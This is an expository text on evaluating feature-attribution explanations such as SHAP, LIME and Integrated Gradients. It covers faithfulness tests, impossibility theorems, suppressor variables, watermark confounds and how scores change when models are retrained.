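The results of both tests depend on which features the tester removes together. A third explanation of the lender's score illustrates this. Explanation Z comes from feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time and reports how far the score drops, so it gives the home 30 and the job and guarantor 0 each. The table compares removing each feature alone with removing each pair.

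| Explanation | Correlation, single features | Correlation, pairs | Infidelity, single features | Infidelity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (SHAP) | 1 | −1 | 267 | 267 |
| Y | 0.28 | −0.28 | 533 | 533 |
| Z (ablation) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 533 |

The correlation for the SHAP explanation falls from 1 to −1. Removing the job and the guarantor together causes a 40-point drop, the largest for any pair, but that pair has the smallest total in X. The correlation is so extreme partly because there are only three sets to compare, but it reverses because the job and the guarantor interact, and real models have interactions too.

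Z scores perfectly when the tester removes single features, even though it leaves 40 of the 70 points unexplained. This is almost circular, because ablation and the test perform the same calculation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern across 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. On a test that correlates feature scores with output changes, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 across groups of models and predictions, while Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57. They suggest that the shared logic inflated ablation's results. On a second faithfulness test, which removes features in order of importance, ablation, Kernel SHAP and LIME got almost the same scores.

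### Explanations built to pass the test

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a high score can mislead. It describes a program that searches directly for the heatmap with the best insertion score. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the program scored 0.849 with one classifier, while the best established method scored 0.566. But its heatmaps were scattered fragments, and its deletion score of 0.207 was the worst of all the methods (lower is better).

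Zhang and McMillan then gave the program an all-black image and a category chosen in advance. For the convolutional networks they tested, it made the classifier output that category in 93% to 100% of attempts. The search had found patterns of editing that could produce the output without any image content to recognise. Zhang and McMillan confirmed the problem by switching off the internal units that supported the original prediction, which left most of the insertion score intact.

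Optimising for a test does not necessarily ruin an explanation. Møller and colleagues trained a separate network to produce rankings with good insertion scores, and the rankings also did well on tests the network was not trained for, such as whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Those other tests are better evidence than the insertion score, because the network was trained to raise that score.

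Møller and colleagues also show that a tester can estimate the area under an insertion curve from a random sample of its steps. For outputs between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 185 steps are enough to estimate the area to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many pixels the image has. This certifies the insertion score but not the explanation's faithfulness, since Zhang and McMillan's heatmaps would also get a certified high score.

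### Removing features and retraining

One response to strange inputs is to make the model familiar with them. The ROAR test (short for "remove and retrain") works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked features in each example, say the top 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the edited examples.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original model.

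A large fall in accuracy is evidence that the explanation is faithful. The new model was trained on edited examples, so the fall is more likely to come from lost information than from unfamiliar inputs.

But the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose feature a always equals the outcome, b always copies a, and c is an unrelated coin toss. A model computes a + 0.1c and predicts 1 if the result is above 0.5. A correct explanation names a and c, the two features the model uses. If the tester removes those two, a new model trained without them learns to use b and is right every time. If a wrong explanation names a and b instead, only the coin toss remains, and accuracy falls to 50%. The wrong explanation scores better because removing its features removes all the information about the outcome, including the copy in b that the original model never used.

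The blanks can also leak information. If the explanations for cat pictures always highlight the left side and those for dog pictures the right, a new model can distinguish cats from dogs by the position of the blank. Accuracy then stays high, so a faithful explanation gets a poor score.

### Randomising the model's weights

A randomisation test replaces a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) with random values, often one layer at a time, and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. A related test trains a model on shuffled labels and checks whether its explanations differ from those for the properly trained model. Picard and colleagues report that the original study of this kind found that some methods produced heatmaps that depended only on the input image.

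In the lender's case, a careless method might rank the features by their size in dollars. It would put a salary of 75,000 above a balance of 10,000 even if the tester replaced the weights 1 and 5 with −2 and 3, so the test would correctly reject it.

Passing a randomisation test shows only that the explanation depends in some way on the model's weights. A program that computed exact SHAP scores and then reversed every sign would pass, although it would label each helpful feature as harmful. Researchers therefore use randomisation to rule out methods and other tests to compare the rest.

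### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can contradict one another. Alongside infidelity, they use two that check a selected group of features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the group, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so lower is better. They construct a model with four yes/no features and compare three explanations of one output, using the two top-ranked features as the group:

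| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by a different criterion. The criteria can conflict even when a model doesn't behave strangely, since turning a feature on never lowers this model's output.

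Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in a common form with three parts: which edited inputs the tester compares with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The criteria fall into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation measure whether the explanation's scores match the changes in output. Comprehensiveness and deletion-type tests check whether the output depends on the top-scoring features. Sufficiency and insertion test whether those features are enough to support the output, and a related test checks whether the output stays the same when the other features change.

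They conclude that these criteria measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but a list of scores doesn't specify what it should be accurate about. For example, "Job 40" could mean that the applicant would lose 40 points without the job, or that the job alone is enough for 40 points. Only the second is true for the lender's applicant.

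This agreement on a shared concept comes partly from how they set up the comparison. Their common form covers only criteria that judge an explanation by the outputs of a fixed model. It excludes both ROAR, which changes the model, and the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation.

Shanklin and colleagues choose among criteria by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, and its purpose. They apply this approach to the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, using a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

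For a lender's refusal notice, a reference profile close to the approval threshold is easier to justify than one that passes comfortably. The notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help applicants see where they fell short.

Interactions are harder to handle. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons includes only late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

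Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of criterion open. Their method can show that a criterion needs a better justification, but it doesn't always show which criterion to use. It does at least give testers a reason to choose the criterion before seeing the results, since otherwise, for almost any explanation, they could find a test that it passes.

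### Tests with a known right answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building models whose correct explanations they already know. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained neural networks to compute logical formulas such as "(a or b) and c". They generated 10 random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables and trained a network on each until it made no mistakes. Every network had 12 inputs, so some were always irrelevant.

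The researchers used each variable's degree of responsibility as the right answer. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before changing this one flips the result. If a and b are both true, changing only a leaves "a or b" true. b has to become false first, so k is 1 and a's responsibility is ½. If both are false, changing a is enough, so k is 0 and a's responsibility is 1.

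They then measured how far each method's scores were from the right answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. These are the averages for formulas with 10 variables. Simple formulas use only "and" and "or", while complex ones can also use "not" and "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two parts is true).

| Method | Simple formulas | Complex formulas |
|---|---|---|
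| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX, the paper's own method, ranked first for every size and both kinds of formula. But it estimates responsibility, which the paper also uses as the right answer, while the other methods estimate something else. For "(a or b) and c" with all three true, the responsibilities of a, b and c are 25%, 25% and 50% of the total. The exact Shapley values, with "false" as the reference, are 17%, 17% and 67%, so even a flawless Shapley calculation would be scored as partly wrong.

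Estimation error also seems to explain part of the gap. In a separate test, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues checked how often each method's top features were exactly the relevant ones. For a three-variable formula built from "and" and "or", sampled Shapley values succeeded in 70% of cases and Kernel SHAP in only 5%, although both programs are meant to estimate Shapley values. The researchers ran both at default settings, so Kernel SHAP's poor result may be due more to those settings than to the Shapley value itself.

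The benchmark is most useful for catching gross errors, such as high scores for irrelevant inputs. Its correct answers concern only the input-output function. Other benchmarks with known answers add suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target but help a model cancel noise.

### Asking a language model to grade explanations

Asking a language model to rate explanations takes fewer resources. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities, such as clarity, usefulness for action and faithfulness. The model scored each quality from 1 to 7 while playing the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user, producing more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

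To check GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. The average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693. This was calculated from only 32 pairs of averages, one for each of eight qualities in each of four explanations. It also pools the qualities, so it would be high if people and GPT-5.4 merely agreed that explanations are generally clear but not very useful for action. For faithfulness alone, the correlation across the four explanations was 0.8, and two random rankings of four items agree at least that well one time in six. For usefulness for action, the correlation was −0.894.

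Even perfect agreement with people would not show that the ratings measure faithfulness. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with a deletion test and found a correlation of −0.127. The ratings correlated much more strongly (0.749) with how stable the feature rankings were under small changes to the input, possibly only because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

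Reputation could also have influenced the ratings. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. Logistic regression, which many people consider easy to interpret, got the highest faithfulness ratings of the four model types. If someone had swapped the SHAP scores of two models that made the same prediction, the explanations would have looked just as clear, and neither GPT-5.4 nor the 48 participants could have run the models to detect the swap.

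## What can be inferred about a model from its attribution scores?

Faithfulness tests start with a model and check whether an explanation fits it. Most people who read an explanation start with the scores and want to learn something about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this inference as a hypothesis test.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and uses a rule such as "if income has a positive SHAP score, a higher income would raise the applicant's score". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by the probability that it answers "raise" when that is true and the probability that it answers "lower" when that is true. Each is the lowest probability over all models for which that answer is true.

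For any rule that ignores the scores, the two probabilities add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "raise" gives 1 and 0. The theorem is that no rule based on SHAP scores can achieve a higher sum, so using the scores is no better than guessing.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, meaning its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

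### The proof with one feature

Take a model with a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an applicant at x = 50. With only one feature, completeness gives it the whole gap:

SHAP score = f(50) − average of f.

Whether a higher feature value would help or hurt an applicant cannot be inferred from a SHAP score of 0. For an applicant with x = 50, the models f = x and f = 100 − x both output 50. Both models also have an average output of 50, so the SHAP score of x is 0 in each. But a higher x would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

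Other scores are just as easy to produce. If we lower both models' output by 12.5 everywhere except between 40 and 60, the change covers 80% of the range, so the average falls by 10 and both models now score +10. Raising the output by 12.5 instead gives −10. Neither change affects the output near the applicant. A continuous model can do the same with steep slopes in place of the jumps.

Any rule based only on the scores must output "lower" with the same probability p for two models with the same scores. It is then right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

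The same problem arises with more features, because the model may use only one of them. An attribution method that satisfies linearity and completeness then gives that feature the same score as before and gives the others zero.

The proof applies only to classes of models rich enough to contain such shapes, including neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't apply to a model known to be linear, because marginal SHAP scores then reveal the coefficients.

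### Advice and audits

A positive attribution score does not show that raising the feature would raise the model's output, and a zero score does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion. In it, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

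The marginal version of SHAP gives unused features a score of zero, so a nonzero score, if computed exactly, certifies that the model uses the feature somewhere, though possibly far from the applicant's values. For example, if a model outputs 50 when x is between 40 and 60, and 37.5 otherwise, x gets a score of +10 at x = 50, even though small changes in x there don't affect the output.

A worst case over all possible models may not represent real ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They showed that, under mild conditions, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of these curves.

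They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range to see how the model actually behaved. They then checked whether the scores could predict which direction of change was better and identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as LIME or the model's slope at the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. These results make it much harder to believe that training produces only well-behaved models, a possibility the theorem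 alone leaves open.

### Asking the model directly

The same questions can be easy to answer for someone who can run the model. Suppose we know that the output changes by at most one point per unit change in a feature, and an auditor wants to know whether raising the feature by up to five units could ever change the output by a point or more. The auditor can run the model at +1, +2, +3, +4 and +5. If some increase changed the output by a point, every value less than one unit away from it would also change the output, and at least one of the five test values is always that close. So if all five outputs equal the original, no increase of up to five units changes the output by a point or more, which no SHAP score can certify.

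Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result with random queries. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can change the model's output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model give at least a 90% chance of detecting that sensitivity if it exists, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the approach suits questions about a few features.

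It also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which an outsider may not know. The comparison with SHAP is still fair because the impossibility theorem holds even for someone who knows that limit.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest score

Bilodeau and colleagues' hypotheses concern small changes near one input, but a feature's relevance to a prediction can also be defined logically. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any member is dropped. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, searched for cases where exact Shapley values conflict with this definition.

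One of their cases has four yes/no features and can be read as a loan decision. The lender approves everyone who has a guarantor. Among applicants without one, it refuses those who have none of the other three features (b, c and d), only b and d, or only c and d, and approves everyone else. The rule makes no commercial sense, but a model could still follow it.

The model approves an applicant with d and nothing else. Each kind of applicant it refuses differs from this one in exactly one of b, c and d, so we have to know all three to be sure of approval. Knowing them is enough, with or without a guarantor. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {b, c, d}, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

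Now compute the guarantor's Shapley value, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, with all 16 kinds of applicant equally likely. The effect of learning that this applicant has no guarantor depends on how many of the other features we already know:

| Other features known | Expected output before | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8125 | 0.625 | −0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
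| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The guarantor is equally likely to be in any of the four positions in a random order, so its score is the average of the last column, −0.172. Features b, c and d get 0.120 each, so the guarantor has the largest absolute score even though it is the only irrelevant feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four features on all 16 possible inputs. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of these roughly one million cases, and 62% of the functions had at least one such input. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one, as in the guarantor example, in only a little over 1,500 cases. In models trained on six small public datasets, the share of inputs where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3% to 59%.

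*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four up, there is a function for which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score and a relevant one gets zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar cases for models with continuous inputs and outputs.

### Which value function is at fault?

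*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems solely to the value function, although the title of the 2023 paper attributes them to Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as the 2024 paper and adds that alternative scores that don't use the Shapley value can also give unsatisfactory results.

Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a value v that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the loan case, v becomes 1 only when we know b, c and d, so each gets a third and the guarantor gets zero. In general, a feature's exact score under this rule is zero precisely when the feature is irrelevant, so a zero certifies irrelevance, unlike a zero from ordinary SHAP.

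Under the new rule, however, a set of features that makes approval 99.9% certain counts for no more than the empty set. The scores are also never negative, so readers can't tell from them whether a feature counted against the applicant. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so a score of zero certifies irrelevance only within that sample.

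On 11 datasets, the average similarity between the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of iris flowers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two programs can therefore rank features very differently. The comparison can't show which program is better, because Létoffé and colleagues define a misleading score as one that conflicts with relevance, and the comparison only measures how similar the rankings are.

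The guarantor's score of −0.172 seems defensible, since not having a guarantor lowers the expected output from 0.8125 to 0.625. The score is a fair measure of whether this fact counted for or against the applicant before the other facts were known, but a bad measure of whether the decision would have been safe without it. Readers go wrong when they use the one number to answer both questions.

### Suppressor variables

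A high score does not mean that the feature is connected with the outcome in the world, although many users take it as a sign of this. Suppressor variables, for example, can receive high scores even when they have no statistical association with the outcome.

Suppose one microphone records a speaker and a background hum, while a second is too far from the speaker to record anything but the hum. A program designed to recover the speech should subtract the second recording from the first, even though the second contains no speech.

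Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, analyse a two-variable version, which Wilming and colleagues introduced in 2023. The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are noise. Let both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. By itself, x₂ is useless for predicting y. But the best possible model computes x₁ − 0.8x₂ and predicts +1 if the result is positive. Subtracting 0.8x₂ cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, which raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%.

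If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1.5, the output is 0.8, and the marginal SHAP scores are 2 and −1.2. Since x₂ and y are independent, it would be wrong to read the −1.2 as a sign that high values of x₂ go with y = −1. Martin and Haufe note that one approximation to Shapley values gives the suppressor a score of zero in this example, but not in general. They also consider scoring each feature on its own, which never gives a suppressor a nonzero score but misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two switches of the staircase light.

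### Images with planted shapes

XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe published in 2024, tests for this problem with images. Each 8-by-8-pixel image contains noise and one or two four-block Tetris shapes. In three of the four tasks the model has to tell a T from an L, and in the fourth it has to recognise how the two shapes combine. The correct explanation highlights the shape. In one version the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In another it is blurred, so background pixels carry information about the noise on top of the shape and can act as suppressors. In the 2024 study, attribution methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and in some cases simple edge detectors, which do not use the model at all, did better.

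In the 2026 study, Clark and colleagues tested whether whitening could help. Whitening transforms the data so that the features are no longer correlated. They combined five whitening transformations with 16 attribution methods and three kinds of model, each with at least 80% accuracy. They measured how many of the top-ranked pixels belonged to the shape, and how far the attributed importance would have to move to match the shape.

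Blurred noise made the explanations worse, as the theory of suppressors predicts. On average, three of the transformations made them nearly as good as they were with independent noise, although the benefit varied a lot between attribution methods. The other two helped less. One of these was partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that can't be predicted from the other features. This is surprising, because it is the only one of the five that completely removes the suppressor from the best model in the two-variable example. With many features, however, what remains of each one depends on all the others, and that result no longer holds.

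Whitening requires training a new model on transformed data. The better explanations are of that new model, so whitening cannot repair the explanations of an existing one.

### The defence: attribution reports what the model uses

A defender of attribution can reply that the second microphone's score is correct because the model does use that microphone. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in XAI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. On this view, the planted-shape benchmark penalises correct attributions, because it counts attribution to a background pixel as an error even when the model uses that pixel to cancel noise.

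This is a good defence for questions about the program. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second microphone breaks should see that microphone in the explanation, because accuracy would drop without it. A fairness auditor checking whether a model reads a forbidden feature should also see that feature in the explanation, even if the model uses it only to remove noise from another one.

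It doesn't help a biologist who uses the scores to find genes linked to a disease, or an applicant deciding what to change to become more creditworthy. Either could waste years on a suppressor. It also doesn't address the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose hypotheses were about the model's own output.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The defence implies a testable prediction that if two models use a feature differently, their scores for it should differ. A well-known example seemed to confirm this. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers, to explain a classifier of horses and cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class. Many people concluded that attribution can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut.

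That study had no comparison with a model for which the watermark was uninformative. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, supplied one. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the data:

- confounded, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each;
- no watermark at all.

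Twenty-five networks were trained on each version. Those trained on the confounded version learned the shortcut. They rated a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on confounded test images, but only 79% of the time on balanced ones. The networks trained on the balanced version did so about 89% of the time on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark, and measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever data the network was trained on. The table shows how much of the variation each factor explained. The middle column pools all three kinds of network, and the last compares only the confounded and balanced ones.

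| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark informative during training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP (ε version) | 67% | 3% |
| LRP (αβ version) | 54% | 3% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, or how much something stands out in the image. The watermark's importance scores were highest in the networks trained without watermarked images.

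Some of that importance may be faithful. The watermark did disturb the networks that had never seen one, and their ranking success fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had it. The balanced networks may also have used the watermarked pixels as a suppressor, to cancel the watermark's effect, which is harmless and not something to fix. But the scores were almost worthless for distinguishing the confounded networks from the balanced ones, which someone looking for shortcuts has to do. The study used one type of network and default settings, so other combinations might do better.

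Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the defence. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained the networks again. The pictures and the accuracy stayed essentially the same. But adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance, rather than raising it, under Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. In a separate study with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness when the photograph was brighter, whatever role lightness had played in training.

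### Rebuilding attribution from first principles

A theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) may explain the colour result. It applies to any method that is complete, linear, and gives zero to unused features. For a smooth model, such a method gives each feature a score that is roughly the model's slope with respect to that feature multiplied by the feature's distance from its reference value. The approximation is better when the model curves less. If the reference is 0, bright pixels tend to get large scores when 0 means black, and dark pixels do when 0 means white, because those pixels are far from the reference. Image networks can curve a great deal, so this is only a plausible explanation.

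Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and start again from very simple models. With two features, such a model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. If the input's first feature falls within the rectangle's range, that feature's score is the rectangle's length in the other direction. Otherwise its score is zero. The same rule applies to the second feature.

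Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small rectangles of different heights, and linearity lets us add up their scores. As the rectangles shrink, a feature's score becomes the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other feature varies evenly over its range. In the earlier loan example, the corresponding averages are 45 for having a steady job and 40 for owning a home. These are the values of v that SHAP starts from.

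Other starting scores for the rectangles lead to other known methods, so a designer using the framework has to state what a score should mean in the simplest case. The framework doesn't make the scores better evidence about the model. A third feature that the lender never used would get 30, the average output, so a nonzero score no longer shows that the model uses a feature. With a single feature, the score is the output f(x), so the rising and falling models both get 50.

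Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show why choosing better starting scores won't remove this kind of ambiguity. Every linear method that responds smoothly to changes in the model amounts to a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with weights that don't depend on the model. A higher output at one input can therefore cancel a lower output at another and leave the score unchanged.

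## Do the scores stay the same when the model is retrained?

Lenders and hospitals retrain their models as new data arrives, and the attribution scores can then change even if the predictions hardly do. Scores can also change when nobody retrains anything. There are four sources of change:

- Sampling error: a program estimates the scores from a random sample, so a second run on the same model and input gives different numbers.
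- A small change of input: an applicant's salary goes up by a dollar.
- A new random seed: training uses random numbers, for example to choose which rows of data each decision tree sees, so a repeat on the same data can produce a different model.
- A different model of equal accuracy: the developers could have chosen another type of model, or other settings, that predicted just as well.

Sampling error is always a fault of the scores, but other differences between scores can be correct. For instance, if a lender ignores the bank balance of anyone who earns over 100,000, applicants earning 99,999 and 100,001 should get different explanations.

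### Two runs on the same model

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines explanation multiplicity by comparing two runs of the same process, with the same dataset, task, type of model, explanation method and input. Multiplicity is present if the two explanations differ by more than a chosen threshold with at least a chosen probability. The process includes training, so Hwang and colleagues vary two seeds, one at a time. One controls training, and the other controls which 100 "background" rows of data supply the values of missing features.

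The result depends heavily on how one measures the difference between runs. Suppose four features score 0.100, 0.099, 0.098 and 0.097 in one run, and the same numbers in reverse order in the next. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is only 0.0045, but the ranking is reversed and one of the top three features has been replaced.

The results were similar on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Hwang and colleagues set their thresholds by simulating random disagreement. For a neural network explained with Kernel SHAP, almost no pairs of runs exceeded the threshold for distance, but 49% exceeded the threshold for the top three features. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons, even though the model and the borrower were the same. The dataset has only ten features, so the program could cover all 1,024 coalitions, and the differences probably came mainly from the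 choice of background rows. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

More background rows would reduce this error, but even with 100 rows, one run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Summarising the data by the centres of a few clusters takes less computation. This made repeated runs agree much better with each other, but their scores matched poorly with those computed from all the training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly chosen rows.

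Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the background sample did on small datasets, and less on large ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found a similar pattern on a small dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 features. They call a pair of features unstable if their order flips more than 10% of the time. When they reran Kernel SHAP on one neural network, 47 of the 435 pairs were unstable with 50 background rows, and 18 with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 were unstable.

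### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on the same task. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Models that differ only in their random seed form a subset of the Rashomon set.

Correlated features make the set more varied. Suppose an outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Compare two imperfect models:

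1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂.

Each model has a mean squared error 0.5 × (1 − ρ) above the best possible. This excess is 0.5 if the features are independent but only 0.01 if their correlation is 0.98, which could easily go unnoticed. Yet the first model relies three times as much on x₁ as on x₂, and the second does the opposite. At that correlation, even 2.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ adds only about 0.05 to the error, but it gives x₂ a negative SHAP score for people to whom the other two models give a positive one.

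Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), prove a general version for a common type of linear regression. The coefficients of the near-optimal models fill an ellipsoid, and a coefficient can vary more when its feature covaries more with another feature. They also trained 200 small neural networks that differed only in their random seeds and kept the best 3%, with accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some inputs, these networks agreed closely on the prediction while their slopes pointed in very different directions, so agreement between predictions is weak evidence that the explanations agree.

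### Why no ranking can suit every model

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that people might want in a ranking of features:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model in the set.
- Complete: it decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution methods, which concerns what the scores add up to.)

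No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when two equally accurate models, f and g, disagree about the order of two features. Suppose feature a has the higher score in f and feature b has the higher score in g. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking puts the same one first for both models. If that feature is a, the ranking is not faithful to g, and if it is b, the ranking is not faithful to f.

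Caraker and colleagues compare this with Arrow's theorem about voting, but concede that Arrow's is much deeper, since a fixed ranking obviously can't agree with two models that disagree. It is harder to show that such models exist. One argument uses symmetry. If swapping a and b leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping the two inputs of any model that favours a gives an equally accurate model that favours b. Real features are rarely so symmetric, but the linear example shows that close correlation can be enough.

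The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP affects how large the disagreement is. In the earlier copying example, marginal SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to whichever feature the model reads, so the scores for a model that reads only a conflict with those for a model that reads only b. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally under both models, so their scores agree. But if b matches a only 90% of the time, the conditional scores for a person with a = b = 1 are 0.3 for the feature the model reads and 0.2 for the other, so the two models again rank the features differently.

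Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified the impossibility theorem assuming only that models that disagree exist. The quantitative results need more assumptions, and the whole formalisation uses 16 axioms. Lean checks that the results follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true of real models.

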